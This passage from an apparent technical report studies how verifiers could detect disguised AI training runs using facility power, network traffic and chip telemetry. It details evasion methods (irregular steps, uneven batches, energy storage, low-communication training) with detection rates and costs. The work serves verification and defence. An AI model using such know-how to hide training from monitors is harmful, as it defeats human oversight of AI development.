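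A second signal can be useful even when no one is trying to disguise AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Adding network traffic or on-chip readings might make that possible.

A verifier could learn the permitted combinations by recording declared work on all channels together, as Kimpson did with the current of one GPU. An evader would then have to imitate the declared job, which is harder than just looking unlike training. The margin was thin with current alone. Training that ran beside declared inference on the same GPU scored as low as 0.658, while the uncertainty range of the alarm threshold extended up to 0.641. A second channel, such as traffic between chips, might widen that margin, but Kimpson did not measure that traffic.

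Inconsistent readings help the verifier only if the evader can't easily make them consistent. In Zaro's tests on network attacks, the versions with consistent measurements evaded detection about as well as those without. Comparing signals from AI chips can therefore expose an evader only to the extent that the signals are physically linked.

### What links the signals

Training takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass on the same tokens. An evader can spread the energy for that arithmetic over time but, Rahman and Tajdari argue, cannot avoid using it. But arithmetic and energy are only loosely linked. In their matched-energy test, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 41% of an A100's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

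Timing also links the signals, and it might have exposed that same run. The A100 in the honest run was idle for most of the ten seconds, while the one in the cheating run was busy for most of them. A trusted utilization reading would probably have shown the difference, and the shape of the power trace, which the test ignored, might have too.

Useful inference also produces answers. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the data center's boundary could let an operator show later that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. A verifier could also compare the volume of answers with the energy the chips used. Decoy inference, which some disguises mix with training, uses energy without serving a customer. If its answers never leave the building, the energy used per answer sent out goes up. This check would be rough, since the energy per answer also depends on the model, the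 length of the answers and how many requests the chips process together.

Traffic is linked to the weight updates. In ordinary data-parallel training, each update requires an exchange of fixed size, so

$$\text{traffic per hour} = \text{bytes per update} \times \text{updates per hour}$$

Network traffic during training alternates regularly between bursts and steady phases. *HyGra* (2026), a simulator of data-center networks, relies on this regularity to save time by modelling the steady phases in less detail. To reduce traffic, an operator has to make the updates smaller or less frequent, and either change affects learning.

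Reducing the memory used in training can increase the computation it requires. A common training setup keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer averages, while inference needs about 2 for the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 112 GB against 14 GB, before activations or caches. The operator can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the computation, since the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The extra computation takes energy and time.

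Hiding one sign of training sometimes creates another. One of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises reserved memory early to hide the growth in memory use during training. In response, the researchers measured how much memory use changed in the first 30 seconds and how long it took to level off.

### Power outside the GPU

The most direct evidence that disguising one signal can disturb another comes from Rahman and Tajdari's experiment on a desktop computer. They ran 49 workloads on its consumer GPU, 36 of them disguised training, while a smart plug recorded the whole computer's power every second. Subtracting the GPU's reported power from the plug's reading gives the power used by the rest of the computer.

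The parts of the computer other than the GPU used 68–80 W during ordinary machine-learning and scientific work, but 180–230 W under four families of disguise, because these kept the main processor busy. They disrupted the timing of training, made training look like a model learning while it serves requests, mixed training with inference, or accumulated gradients over several batches before each update. The GPU's own readings did not show the extra work.

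Total power alone would not have revealed it either. Rahman and Tajdari fitted a line to the 13 undisguised workloads:

$$\text{wall power} = 0.97 \times \text{GPU power} + 76\ \text{W}$$

with a typical error of 38 W. If the GPU reports 200 W, the plug should read about 270 W. One of the four disguises would bring it to 380–430 W, which is three to four times the typical error above the prediction. But an honest job that draws 330 W on the GPU also brings the plug to about 400 W. The reading is suspicious only in combination with the GPU's.

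The wall-power meter would have helped less with the disguises that are hardest to catch from the GPU's readings alone. When the families were held out, the detector that used only those readings caught 100% of three of the four and 87% of the fourth, dilution. It caught only 59% of training at low utilization, for which Rahman and Tajdari report no such excess. They did not include the two families designed from the detector's internals in the wall-power test.

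None of the disguises was designed to fool a wall meter. The extra processor work may come from how the programs were written, in which case a more careful evader could reduce it. The extra power would also be harder to notice in a data center. A server with eight 700 W GPUs draws at least 5,600 W under full load, so an extra 130 W would add only about 2%, unless it grew with the number of GPUs.

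Comparing reported power with the verifier's meter could also help detect forged readings. If the operator replays counters from an earlier permitted job, they will agree with each other, but the replayed power also has to match the metered power second by second. The operator could look for an old job with a similar power trace, or change only the reported power. Changing only the power might make it inconsistent with the reported temperature and utilization. Nobody seems to have tested how closely a forgery could match.

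### A meter that follows a wandering rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight families of disguise in simulation against their facility-power detector. The tests cover only one channel, but they provide the clearest figures for how much an operator must give up to hide a signal.

The detector looks for the cadence of training, which in their model lies between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. It then searches for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score is

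$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

where $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$, numbered from 1 to 23, and $L_j$ is the logarithm of its strength relative to the middle of the band. Each jump to a neighboring frequency costs one point. A real cadence that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path follows it. Inference has strong fluctuations too, but they don't form a continuous path. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91.

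A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, detected 98% of undisguised runs with a steady cadence but only 23% when the cadence wandered by 0.4 Hz. The tracker detected all of them in both cases, but it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, the dips and peaks of a one-second step cancel out, and detection falls to about a third.

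The table shows the most that each disguise hid from each of the two kinds of test at a 1% false-alarm rate. The costs are for the settings that hid the most from the tracker, except for the drifting cadence, whose cost is for the setting that hid the most from the fixed test.

| Disguise | Windows hidden from a fixed-frequency test | Windows hidden from the tracker | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
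| Irregular pauses between steps | 88% | 24% | 159% more time |
| Drifting cadence | 71% | Up to 3% | 356% more time |
| Very uneven work per step, with more on average | 88% | 55% | No extra time per token, 267% more computation |
| Very uneven work per step, with the same average | Not given | 73% | No extra time per token expected, 93% more computation |
| The other five families | Varied | None | Mostly unmeasured |

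The slowdown figures here measure extra time per token, so 159% means training takes 2.6 times as long. Gargiulo and Kulp report the share of speed lost instead. Their 28–69% corresponds to 39–226% more time, so the two sets of disguises slow training by broadly similar amounts.

The other five families include dilution, but the simulation diluted the run by putting more small training and fine-tuning jobs on the same meter, not more inference. The perfect detection rate is therefore only weak evidence that a run hidden among customers' requests would be detected.

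### A disguise that costs no throughput

Uneven work per step is the main counterexample to the idea that hiding training always slows it down. The chips never wait, so the operator processes as many tokens an hour as before. The cost appears in learning instead. Accumulating more data before an update makes the update more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard model in which the progress per unit of data is proportional to

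$$\frac{1}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $B$ is the amount of data in the update and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is a property of the training run that measures how noisy the gradients are. In their experiment $B_{\text{noise}}$ was about 14 units and an ordinary update used 8. An update with 64 units would then make only $22/78 \approx 28\%$ as much progress per unit of data.

To measure how much the disguises slow learning, they trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. With the strongest disguise, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings to suit it. It is uncertain whether this holds for a frontier model. For the disguise with more work on average, the formula predicts 184% more computation when $B_{\text{noise}}$ equals the ordinary update size, and 53% more when it is sixteen times as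 large. The experiment also measured 267% more computation where the formula predicted 163%. An operator whose ordinary updates are small relative to $B_{\text{noise}}$ might need much less extra computation than the experiment suggests.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated 200 day-long runs with the strongest disguise and combined the results of the five-minute windows. Each window gets a p-value, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated permitted windows that score at least as high. The test converts it to

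$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiplies these values together as the windows arrive. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while one with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Five windows in a row at 0.01 would therefore set off the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

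The test flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. So a disguise that hides 73% of windows still usually fails to hide a run. For nearly all the runs that went undetected for the full day, the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for longer would probably not have exposed them. Whether a run escaped depended largely on its cadence, which the simulation drew at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a favorable cadence, and so might escape more often than the 13% in this test.

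The tracker uses only the best path. Adding up the evidence from all paths recovered some of the lost detection, raising the rate in single windows from 28% to 36%. Most of the disguise's effect remained, so the verifier would need either a different feature of the power trace or another channel.

### Matching dips in power to bursts of traffic

When the amount of work between updates varies, training loses its regular rhythm, but each update still brings a burst of network traffic and a dip in power. Changing the time between updates shifts both together, so a verifier could test whether the dips and bursts coincide instead of looking for a regular rhythm.

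The correlation between power and traffic measures how closely the two are linked. In an ideal training run it would be −1, even with irregular steps, because power is always low when traffic is high. Other work behind the same meter would weaken it. Suppose it weakens to −0.1, and the correlation for permitted work averages zero. With two independent readings a second, chance typically produces a correlation of about ±0.04 over five minutes and ±0.012 over an hour. A correlation of −0.1 would therefore be hard to tell from chance after five minutes but obvious after an hour.

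In practice, successive readings aren't independent, so the verifier would need to take readings for longer. The two instruments' clocks also have to agree to within a fraction of a second. This is achievable on a small scale, since Rahman and Tajdari's plug and GPU readings were typically 0.08 seconds apart. Overlapping the exchange with computation is a larger difficulty, because it makes the dip shallower. Some permitted inference also waits for data from other chips, so its correlation may not be zero.

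Nobody appears to have tried this check on disguised training. Network measurements might be enough without the power meter. Jiang and colleagues locate training steps by the pauses between bursts of traffic, and uneven work doesn't remove those pauses or shrink the messages. The disguise with more work on average does reduce traffic, because it makes only about a third as many updates per token, but the eight-chip example would still average about 8 GB per chip per second, down from 24.5 GB.

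### Flattening the load with stored energy

An operator could also change the power draw recorded at the facility's meter without changing the computation. Kimpson and colleagues discuss placing batteries or similar storage between the chips and the meter. The storage would supply energy while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. Training would run at full speed, but the operator would pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in every cycle. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but they accept that large enough storage would erase the rhythm at the meter.

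The energy still has to flow through the store. Leaving out losses,

$$P_{\text{meter}} = P_{\text{chips}} + P_{\text{store}}$$

where $P_{\text{store}}$ is positive when the store charges and negative when it discharges. Suppose the chips draw 100 MW for 70% of each step and 70 MW for the rest. To hold the facility's meter at a steady 91 MW, the store has to supply 9 MW while the chips compute and absorb 21 MW while they communicate. Its own flow therefore swings by 30 MW, exactly as much as the chips' power does, and at the same cadence.

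Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter on the energy store, or between the store and the chips. Both meters could stay outside the servers if the store serves a row of racks or the whole building. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier has to measure closer to the chips, where access is harder to negotiate. A verifier who finds storage can't conclude from that alone that the operator is disguising training, since operators also have good reasons to smooth their load for the power grid.

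Energy storage doesn't change the chips' activity or the traffic between them. Trusted GPU readings would still rise and fall while the facility's meter reading stayed flat, and a network tap would still record each exchange. In this case, a second signal would defeat a disguise that completely hides the first.

### Training that communicates less

For network traffic, the counterexample is a training method called DiLoCo. It divides the chips into groups, each with a full copy of the model, and every group trains alone for many steps before it shares how its weights have changed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Google in which the groups don't have to keep pace with each other. A central program collects the changes from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends back the result while the groups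 continue training.

This version needs about a hundred times less bandwidth between groups than ordinary data-parallel training, with little or no loss in quality. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups, averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for the ordinary method. Results were also comparable for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard and colleagues developed the method to cope with hardware failures, so an operator with nothing to hide might adopt it too.

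*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all groups synchronize with each other, and its results range from comparable to nearly identical to DiLoCo's. A verifier who relies on heavy traffic between groups therefore can't assume that an operator who avoids it will get much worse training results.

The remaining traffic may still look unlike inference. Douillard and colleagues divide the model into 24 parts and have each group send and receive one part at every step. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a part is about 0.6 GB. A transfer of that size every second is small for training but very large for text. Each group also still runs ordinary data-parallel training internally, so a tap inside the group would detect the usual bursts. The verifier therefore has to know where the groups begin and end, or tap enough links that some lie inside a group.

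The same method could also weaken the rhythm at the facility's meter. When all the chips work in step, their dips in power line up. If eight equal groups run out of step, their swings partly cancel and typically add up to about $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times one group's swing instead of 8 times, so the rhythm would be about a third as strong. Groups with different chips also run at different speeds, which would spread the rhythm over several frequencies. In one test, the slowest group trailed the fastest by 18%.

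Kimpson and colleagues did not intend their tracker for training runs without a common step. In a related simulation, they represented asynchronous training as a single run with an irregular, drifting rhythm, and three detectors caught it 47%, 59% and 100% of the time. They did not model several groups of chips, so the result is only a rough guide. A meter on one group's racks should still record a strong rhythm, because the chips within the group stay in step.

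Low-communication training can therefore weaken two signals at once, with little downside. It works against the sensors that cover the largest areas but probably has little effect on those near the chips.

### Disguises by channel

The table lists the evidence for each family. "Measured" means an experiment on real hardware, "simulated" means a computer model, and "derived" means the effect follows from how training works but nobody has tested it. Percentages are detection rates unless marked otherwise, and they come from held-out tests where these exist. The experiments used different hardware and evaders, so the rates across a row can't be multiplied.

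| Disguise family | Power | Traffic between chips | On-chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular step timing | Measured: at least 99.9% with a probe. Simulated: up to 24% of windows missed at a facility | Derived: exchanges of the same size at uneven intervals | Measured: 100% |
| Uneven work per step | Simulated: up to 73% of windows missed | Derived: exchanges of the same size, which still coincide with dips in power | Unknown |
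| Slower or throttled training | Measured: 100% with a probe | Derived: the same bytes per step, but fewer steps an hour | Measured: 98% with slower clocks, 59% at low utilization |
| Training diluted with inference | Measured: 99–100% with a probe, and 180–230 W outside the GPU on a desktop | Derived: exchanges of the same size, further apart | Measured: 87% on one GPU, at least 99.6% on several |
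| Diluted LoRA | Measured: 48–88% with a probe, at least 98% with a rule for dips | Derived: smaller exchanges, further apart | Measured: 43% |
| Training beside inference on the same chip | Measured: 100% with a probe | Derived: exchanges on top of inference traffic | Unknown |
| Reduced memory use | Derived: more energy if the chip recomputes results | Unknown | Measured: 98% |
| Low-communication training | Derived: a weaker rhythm at the facility, little change at one group | Measured: about 100 times less between groups, ordinary traffic within them | Derived: little change |
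| Stored energy | Derived: flat at the facility, full rhythm at the store | Derived: no change | Derived: no change |

The traffic column contains no detection rates, so it is impossible to say how much checking power against traffic would add in practice. Several entries in the column suggest that a network tap would expose disguises that work against power monitoring, but they depend on assumptions about how the operator trains.

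The rows still suggest when hiding one signal is likely to disturb another. Camouflage that adds something, such as extra processor work or energy storage, tends to leave a trace where it is added. Making the timing irregular leaves the network exchanges intact. But doing less training at a time reduces the evidence on every channel without necessarily creating a mismatch between them.

In the invented data center, suppose the evader runs the suspect job for a tenth of the time and the permitted job, with the same traffic, for the rest. Average power falls from 600 W to 375 W while traffic stays at 40 GB/s. That is only 25 W above the prediction, less than the typical error of 30 W, so a check on averages would probably miss it. A sensor fast enough to separate the two jobs would still record 600 W at 40 GB/s whenever the suspect job ran. Without such a sensor, the verifier would have to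 combine many windows and know the normal power level of permitted work to within a few watts. This disguise makes training take ten times as long on the same chips. Smaller updates, as in diluted LoRA, can weaken the trace further without slowing training as much, but they limit what the model can learn.

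## Telling a disguise from unusual but permitted work

A mismatch between signals is evidence of a disguise only if permitted work rarely produces it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one monitored facility in a hundred is hiding training, and that 90% of those facilities have an unusually flat power draw. If 1% of honest facilities also have a flat draw, finding one raises the chance of hidden training from 1% to about 48%. If 60% of honest facilities have a flat draw, the chance rises only to about 1.5%. Many honest operators now flatten their power draw for reasons unrelated to verification.

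### "Is this training?" and "Is this the declared work?"

A verifier can check whether a chip is training, or whether it is doing the work its operator declared. Checking for training requires a classifier that learns from labeled examples of training and permitted work, like the one Rahman and Tajdari built. Checking for the declared work requires a one-class model, which learns only from recordings of that work and flags anything that differs from them.

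Kimpson compared the two on 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The one-class model was an isolation forest, which splits the recordings of declared work at random values. If only a few splits separate a new five-second window from the rest, it counts as unusual. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

The same model flagged nearly every window of hidden training and, as a continuous monitor, caught all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are unusual. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

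The classifier, which had learned from training on the same GPU, also caught every episode. Its weakest result was 76%, on a run with irregular step timing. The two detectors differed more in how they treated other work:

| | One-class model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Declared work only | Declared work, training, disguises and non-AI work |
| Alarms in 0.475 hours of declared inference | 0 | 3 |
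| Alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 1 | 0 |
| Share of time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 99.8% | 0% |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work is undeclared | The work resembles training |

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It ran declared inference for less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate would add up to about 1,200 false alarms an hour in a data center with 10,000 GPUs and a probe on each. A verifier there could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips trigger alarms at once, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips. This approach would need testing on a cluster rather than on Kimpson's single GPU.

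The disguises were also easier to detect than those in some earlier tests, because none was adapted to evade the detector and they did not include diluted LoRA.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from the one-class model indicates that work is undeclared, but not that it is training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score doesn't make training more likely. The one-class model also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them, and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

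Flagging unusual workloads works best if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, because any undeclared workload then needs an explanation. If the agreement bans only large training runs, a customer who starts a new simulation could be flagged without breaking any rule.

The verifier could use a classifier to decide which alarms to investigate first. In Kimpson's test, the classifier never raised an alarm during the non-AI work that kept the one-class model's alarm on. But if the verifier dismissed every alarm that the classifier didn't confirm, an evader would only have to fool the classifier.

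### How an incomplete record blinds the monitor

The one-class model needs recordings of every declared job. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the model flagged all prefill work. When the recordings contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. False alarms like these make the monitor useless, but the verifier notices them.

Kimpson also found an error that can happen without any cheating and that the verifier would not notice. The model was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold included both decode and idling. The idle windows therefore scored very high and raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so it seemed to be working perfectly.

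An operator may need to cheat only briefly during the recording that sets the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows in that recording, which completely hid one run of training beside inference. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and make sure that no training takes place during it. It also has to record on several days, because a model based on about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run.

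The verifier can check whether a monitor still detects training by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the alarm goes off. This would have exposed the error with the idle recordings, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training, because after that change the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training and missed only the run that most resembled inference. A useful test therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as a good disguise would. Although the one-class model learns without examples of disguises, the verifier still needs them to check that it works.

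### Permitted work that resembles training

The more varied the permitted work is, the more room there is for a disguise to look like some of it. One way to measure the overlap is arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

To process one token through a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights of 2 bytes each, a chip does about 34 million operations and reads about 34 million bytes, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. If it processes 512 tokens together, it does 512 times as much arithmetic but reads the weights only once, and the intensity rises to about 410. Training has a high intensity for this reason, but so do prefill and large-batch inference.

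Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training settings (35%) fell in the range of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Some image classifiers entered the range when they processed larger batches, and others when they processed one image at a time. Decode stayed outside the range. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for awkward cases, so 35% is not an estimate of how much real work overlaps with training.

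A regular rhythm isn't unique to training either. Kimpson and colleagues point out that servers that only run prefill under steady load, or that process large batches of requests offline, may repeat synchronized passes much as training does. The power-management system of one A100 also produced fluctuations at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, which is within the range their tracker searches (0.3 Hz and above). They suggest listing each facility's known rhythms, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors, but an evader who knew the list could train at one of the listed rhythms. Some agreements may also permit fine-tuning or small training runs. The tracker would detect those too, and it can't measure the size of a run.

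Training a classifier on more disguises can make it flag more permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their detector, and Kimpson tried both on the new recordings. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of declared prefill, but it completely missed one of three runs of training beside inference. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs but flagged 100% of the prefill. The two laboratories sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of this result. Still, a verifier who tested only for missed training would have chosen the version that flags all the prefill.

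Adding channels can separate jobs that look alike on one channel. But the verifier then has to record every normal combination of permitted jobs on all channels at once. If each of 20 declared jobs can run alone or share a chip with one other, there are 210 cases to record, before allowing for busy and quiet hours. Nobody has measured how well a monitor works with that much variety. Kimpson used three kinds of declared work. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test workloads such as inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics.

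### Smoothing power for the sake of the grid

Some permitted distortions remove the signal that a power meter would be used to detect. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) explains why operators want to remove it. In a large training run, tens of thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power together, and the facility's draw can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. In one run recorded for the paper, most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Long transmission lines and neighboring generators have natural frequencies in that range, so steady power swings could make them oscillate more and more strongly. Swings at higher frequencies can damage turbine shafts.

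Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a facility's power draw rises or falls, how far it varies in the short term, and how much it fluctuates within a critical band, for example 0.1–20 Hz. That band includes every cadence that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker was designed to find. Pressure on operators is also growing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes an alert issued in May 2026 after NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" from large computing facilities.

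One method is to give the GPUs filler work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on a cluster of GB200s, a recent NVIDIA chip. A small program constantly gives each GPU meaningless arithmetic, which can draw up to 800 W. The program backs off when its instructions start to run slowly, because this indicates that the training job needs the hardware. Training slowed by less than 3%, and its pulses disappeared from the cluster's power readings.

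The GB200 also has a built-in power floor, a minimum set by the operator. The chip burns extra power whenever it would otherwise draw less. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, the highest the GB200 allows, and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. With that floor, a 30% dip in power would shrink to 10%, so the rhythm would remain at about a third of its strength.

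A third method stores energy in the rack. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. In a test during language model training, these power supplies removed most of the variation in power drawn from the grid and cut peak demand by 30%. NVIDIA has since raised the storage to 400 joules per GPU in its Vera Rubin racks, where the GPUs also monitor how full the capacitors are.

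As a rough calculation, suppose a GPU draws 1,200 W for 0.7 seconds of each one-second step and 840 W for the rest, an average of 1,092 W. To hold the draw at that average, the capacitors have to supply 108 W for 0.7 seconds, or about 76 joules, and then recharge. The earlier design's 65 joules is slightly too little, while the newer design's 400 joules is about five times the amount needed, although capacitors can't release all the energy they store.

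Operators who run several jobs can also arrange them so that their power swings partly cancel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes doing this by delaying the start of waiting jobs by a few seconds. The delay is negligible over a run of several hours, and the method needs no energy storage.

### What smoothing does to the detectors

Moderate smoothing may do the verifier little harm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, halving the power fluctuation around the training cadence lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90–100% of the fluctuation near 1 Hz cut detection to 45–63%. The simulations suppressed only a narrow band of frequencies, whereas a large energy store would suppress the cadence at any frequency.

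A power floor could also stop the best rule so far against diluted LoRA from working. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule checks for a dip of at least 32% below the chip's typical current. If a chip usually runs near its rated power and has a floor at 90%, the deepest dip is only about 10%. Nobody has tried the rule on a chip with the floor switched on, and the H200 in their experiment is an older model. But if the estimate is right, honest operators who use the floor to help the grid would defeat the rule without trying to disguise anything.

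Smoothing power use also weakens checks that compare signals. Ordinary training lowers power during each burst of network traffic, so a verifier could look for dips and bursts that coincide. Filler work and energy storage remove the dips, and power then appears unrelated to traffic, as it might in permitted inference. A smoothed training run would produce the same readings whether the operator was honest or trying to hide it.

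### Whether declarations restore the check

How suspicious power smoothing is depends on the facility's declared use. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference doesn't create power patterns like those of training. If so, a facility that declares only inference should have little need for smoothing. But NVIDIA says inference also causes large swings, and it builds capacitors into the racks it sells for both uses. Energy storage in a new inference facility is therefore not evidence of hidden training.

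Filler work and high power floors are more suspicious on chips that only do inference, because they waste energy. If inference draws about half of a chip's maximum power, as Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations, a 90% floor would raise the chip's energy use by 80%. An honest operator would rarely pay for the extra energy. An agreement could require operators to declare their smoothing settings, and to turn off filler work and power floors on inference-only chips unless the grid operator asks for them.

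For other facilities, the verifier could record the declared work with the declared smoothing switched on, so that flat power would no longer set off alarms. But each setting would need its own recording, and a recording can't restore information that the smoothing removed. If smoothed inference and smoothed training produce indistinguishable meter readings, the one-class model will accept both.

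Choukse and colleagues note that filler could be a useful, low-priority job instead of meaningless arithmetic. A verifier can't distinguish the two with a power meter, and so may accept real computation as permitted filler. Meta's filler, by contrast, works only on data inside the processor and doesn't use the GPU's main memory, so it should add almost nothing to memory activity or network traffic. A trusted reading of either could expose filler that is doing real computation.

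### A meter on each side of the smoothing

Kimpson and colleagues propose a second meter between an energy store and the chips. Whether that works depends on where the power draw is smoothed. The table gives each smoothing method's expected effect on ordinary training. Meta has measured the flat draw that filler produces, and NVIDIA has measured the flat draw that capacitors produce on the grid's side. The other entries follow from how the methods work.

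| Smoothing method | Meter on the facility's supply | Meter between the rack's power supply and the GPUs | Tap on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work on the GPU | Flat | Flat or nearly flat | Usual bursts |
| Power floor at 90% | Shallow dips | Shallow dips | Usual bursts |
| Capacitors in the rack | Flat or nearly flat | Full dips | Usual bursts |
| Staggered job starts | Dips partly cancel | Full dips from each job | Usual bursts at different times |

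A second meter restores the check when the smoothing relies on storage. NVIDIA designed its racks to tolerate internal fluctuations, and the capacitors smooth only the power drawn from the grid, so a meter inside the rack would still detect the fluctuations. But the meter would have to be inside the rack, where access is hard to negotiate.

The operator's existing instruments are a poor substitute. Ardestani and colleagues found that power readings from the rack power supplies at Meta were consistently too high, and had to correct them using sensors further up the line. Such an error wouldn't hide a rhythm in the power draw, but it would complicate any comparison of energy on the two sides. Meta's monitoring system also reads even its most important devices only every three seconds, which is too slow for the tracker.

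A second power meter can't undo smoothing done on the GPU itself, because the chip actually draws steady power. That kind of smoothing may remain common even as racks gain more storage. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills dips in power draw on the company's existing training machines, and puts the service life of NVIDIA's built-in features at only one to two years. Choukse and colleagues consider the GB200 feature's lifetime reasonable, but say only years of real use will show how long it lasts.

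A network tap would record the usual bursts whichever method the operator used to flatten the power draw. This is a stronger reason to add a tap than hoping evaders will forget about it, because it applies even when the operator flattened the power draw openly and for good reasons. The verifier would still have to find out how often permitted inference produces similar bursts.
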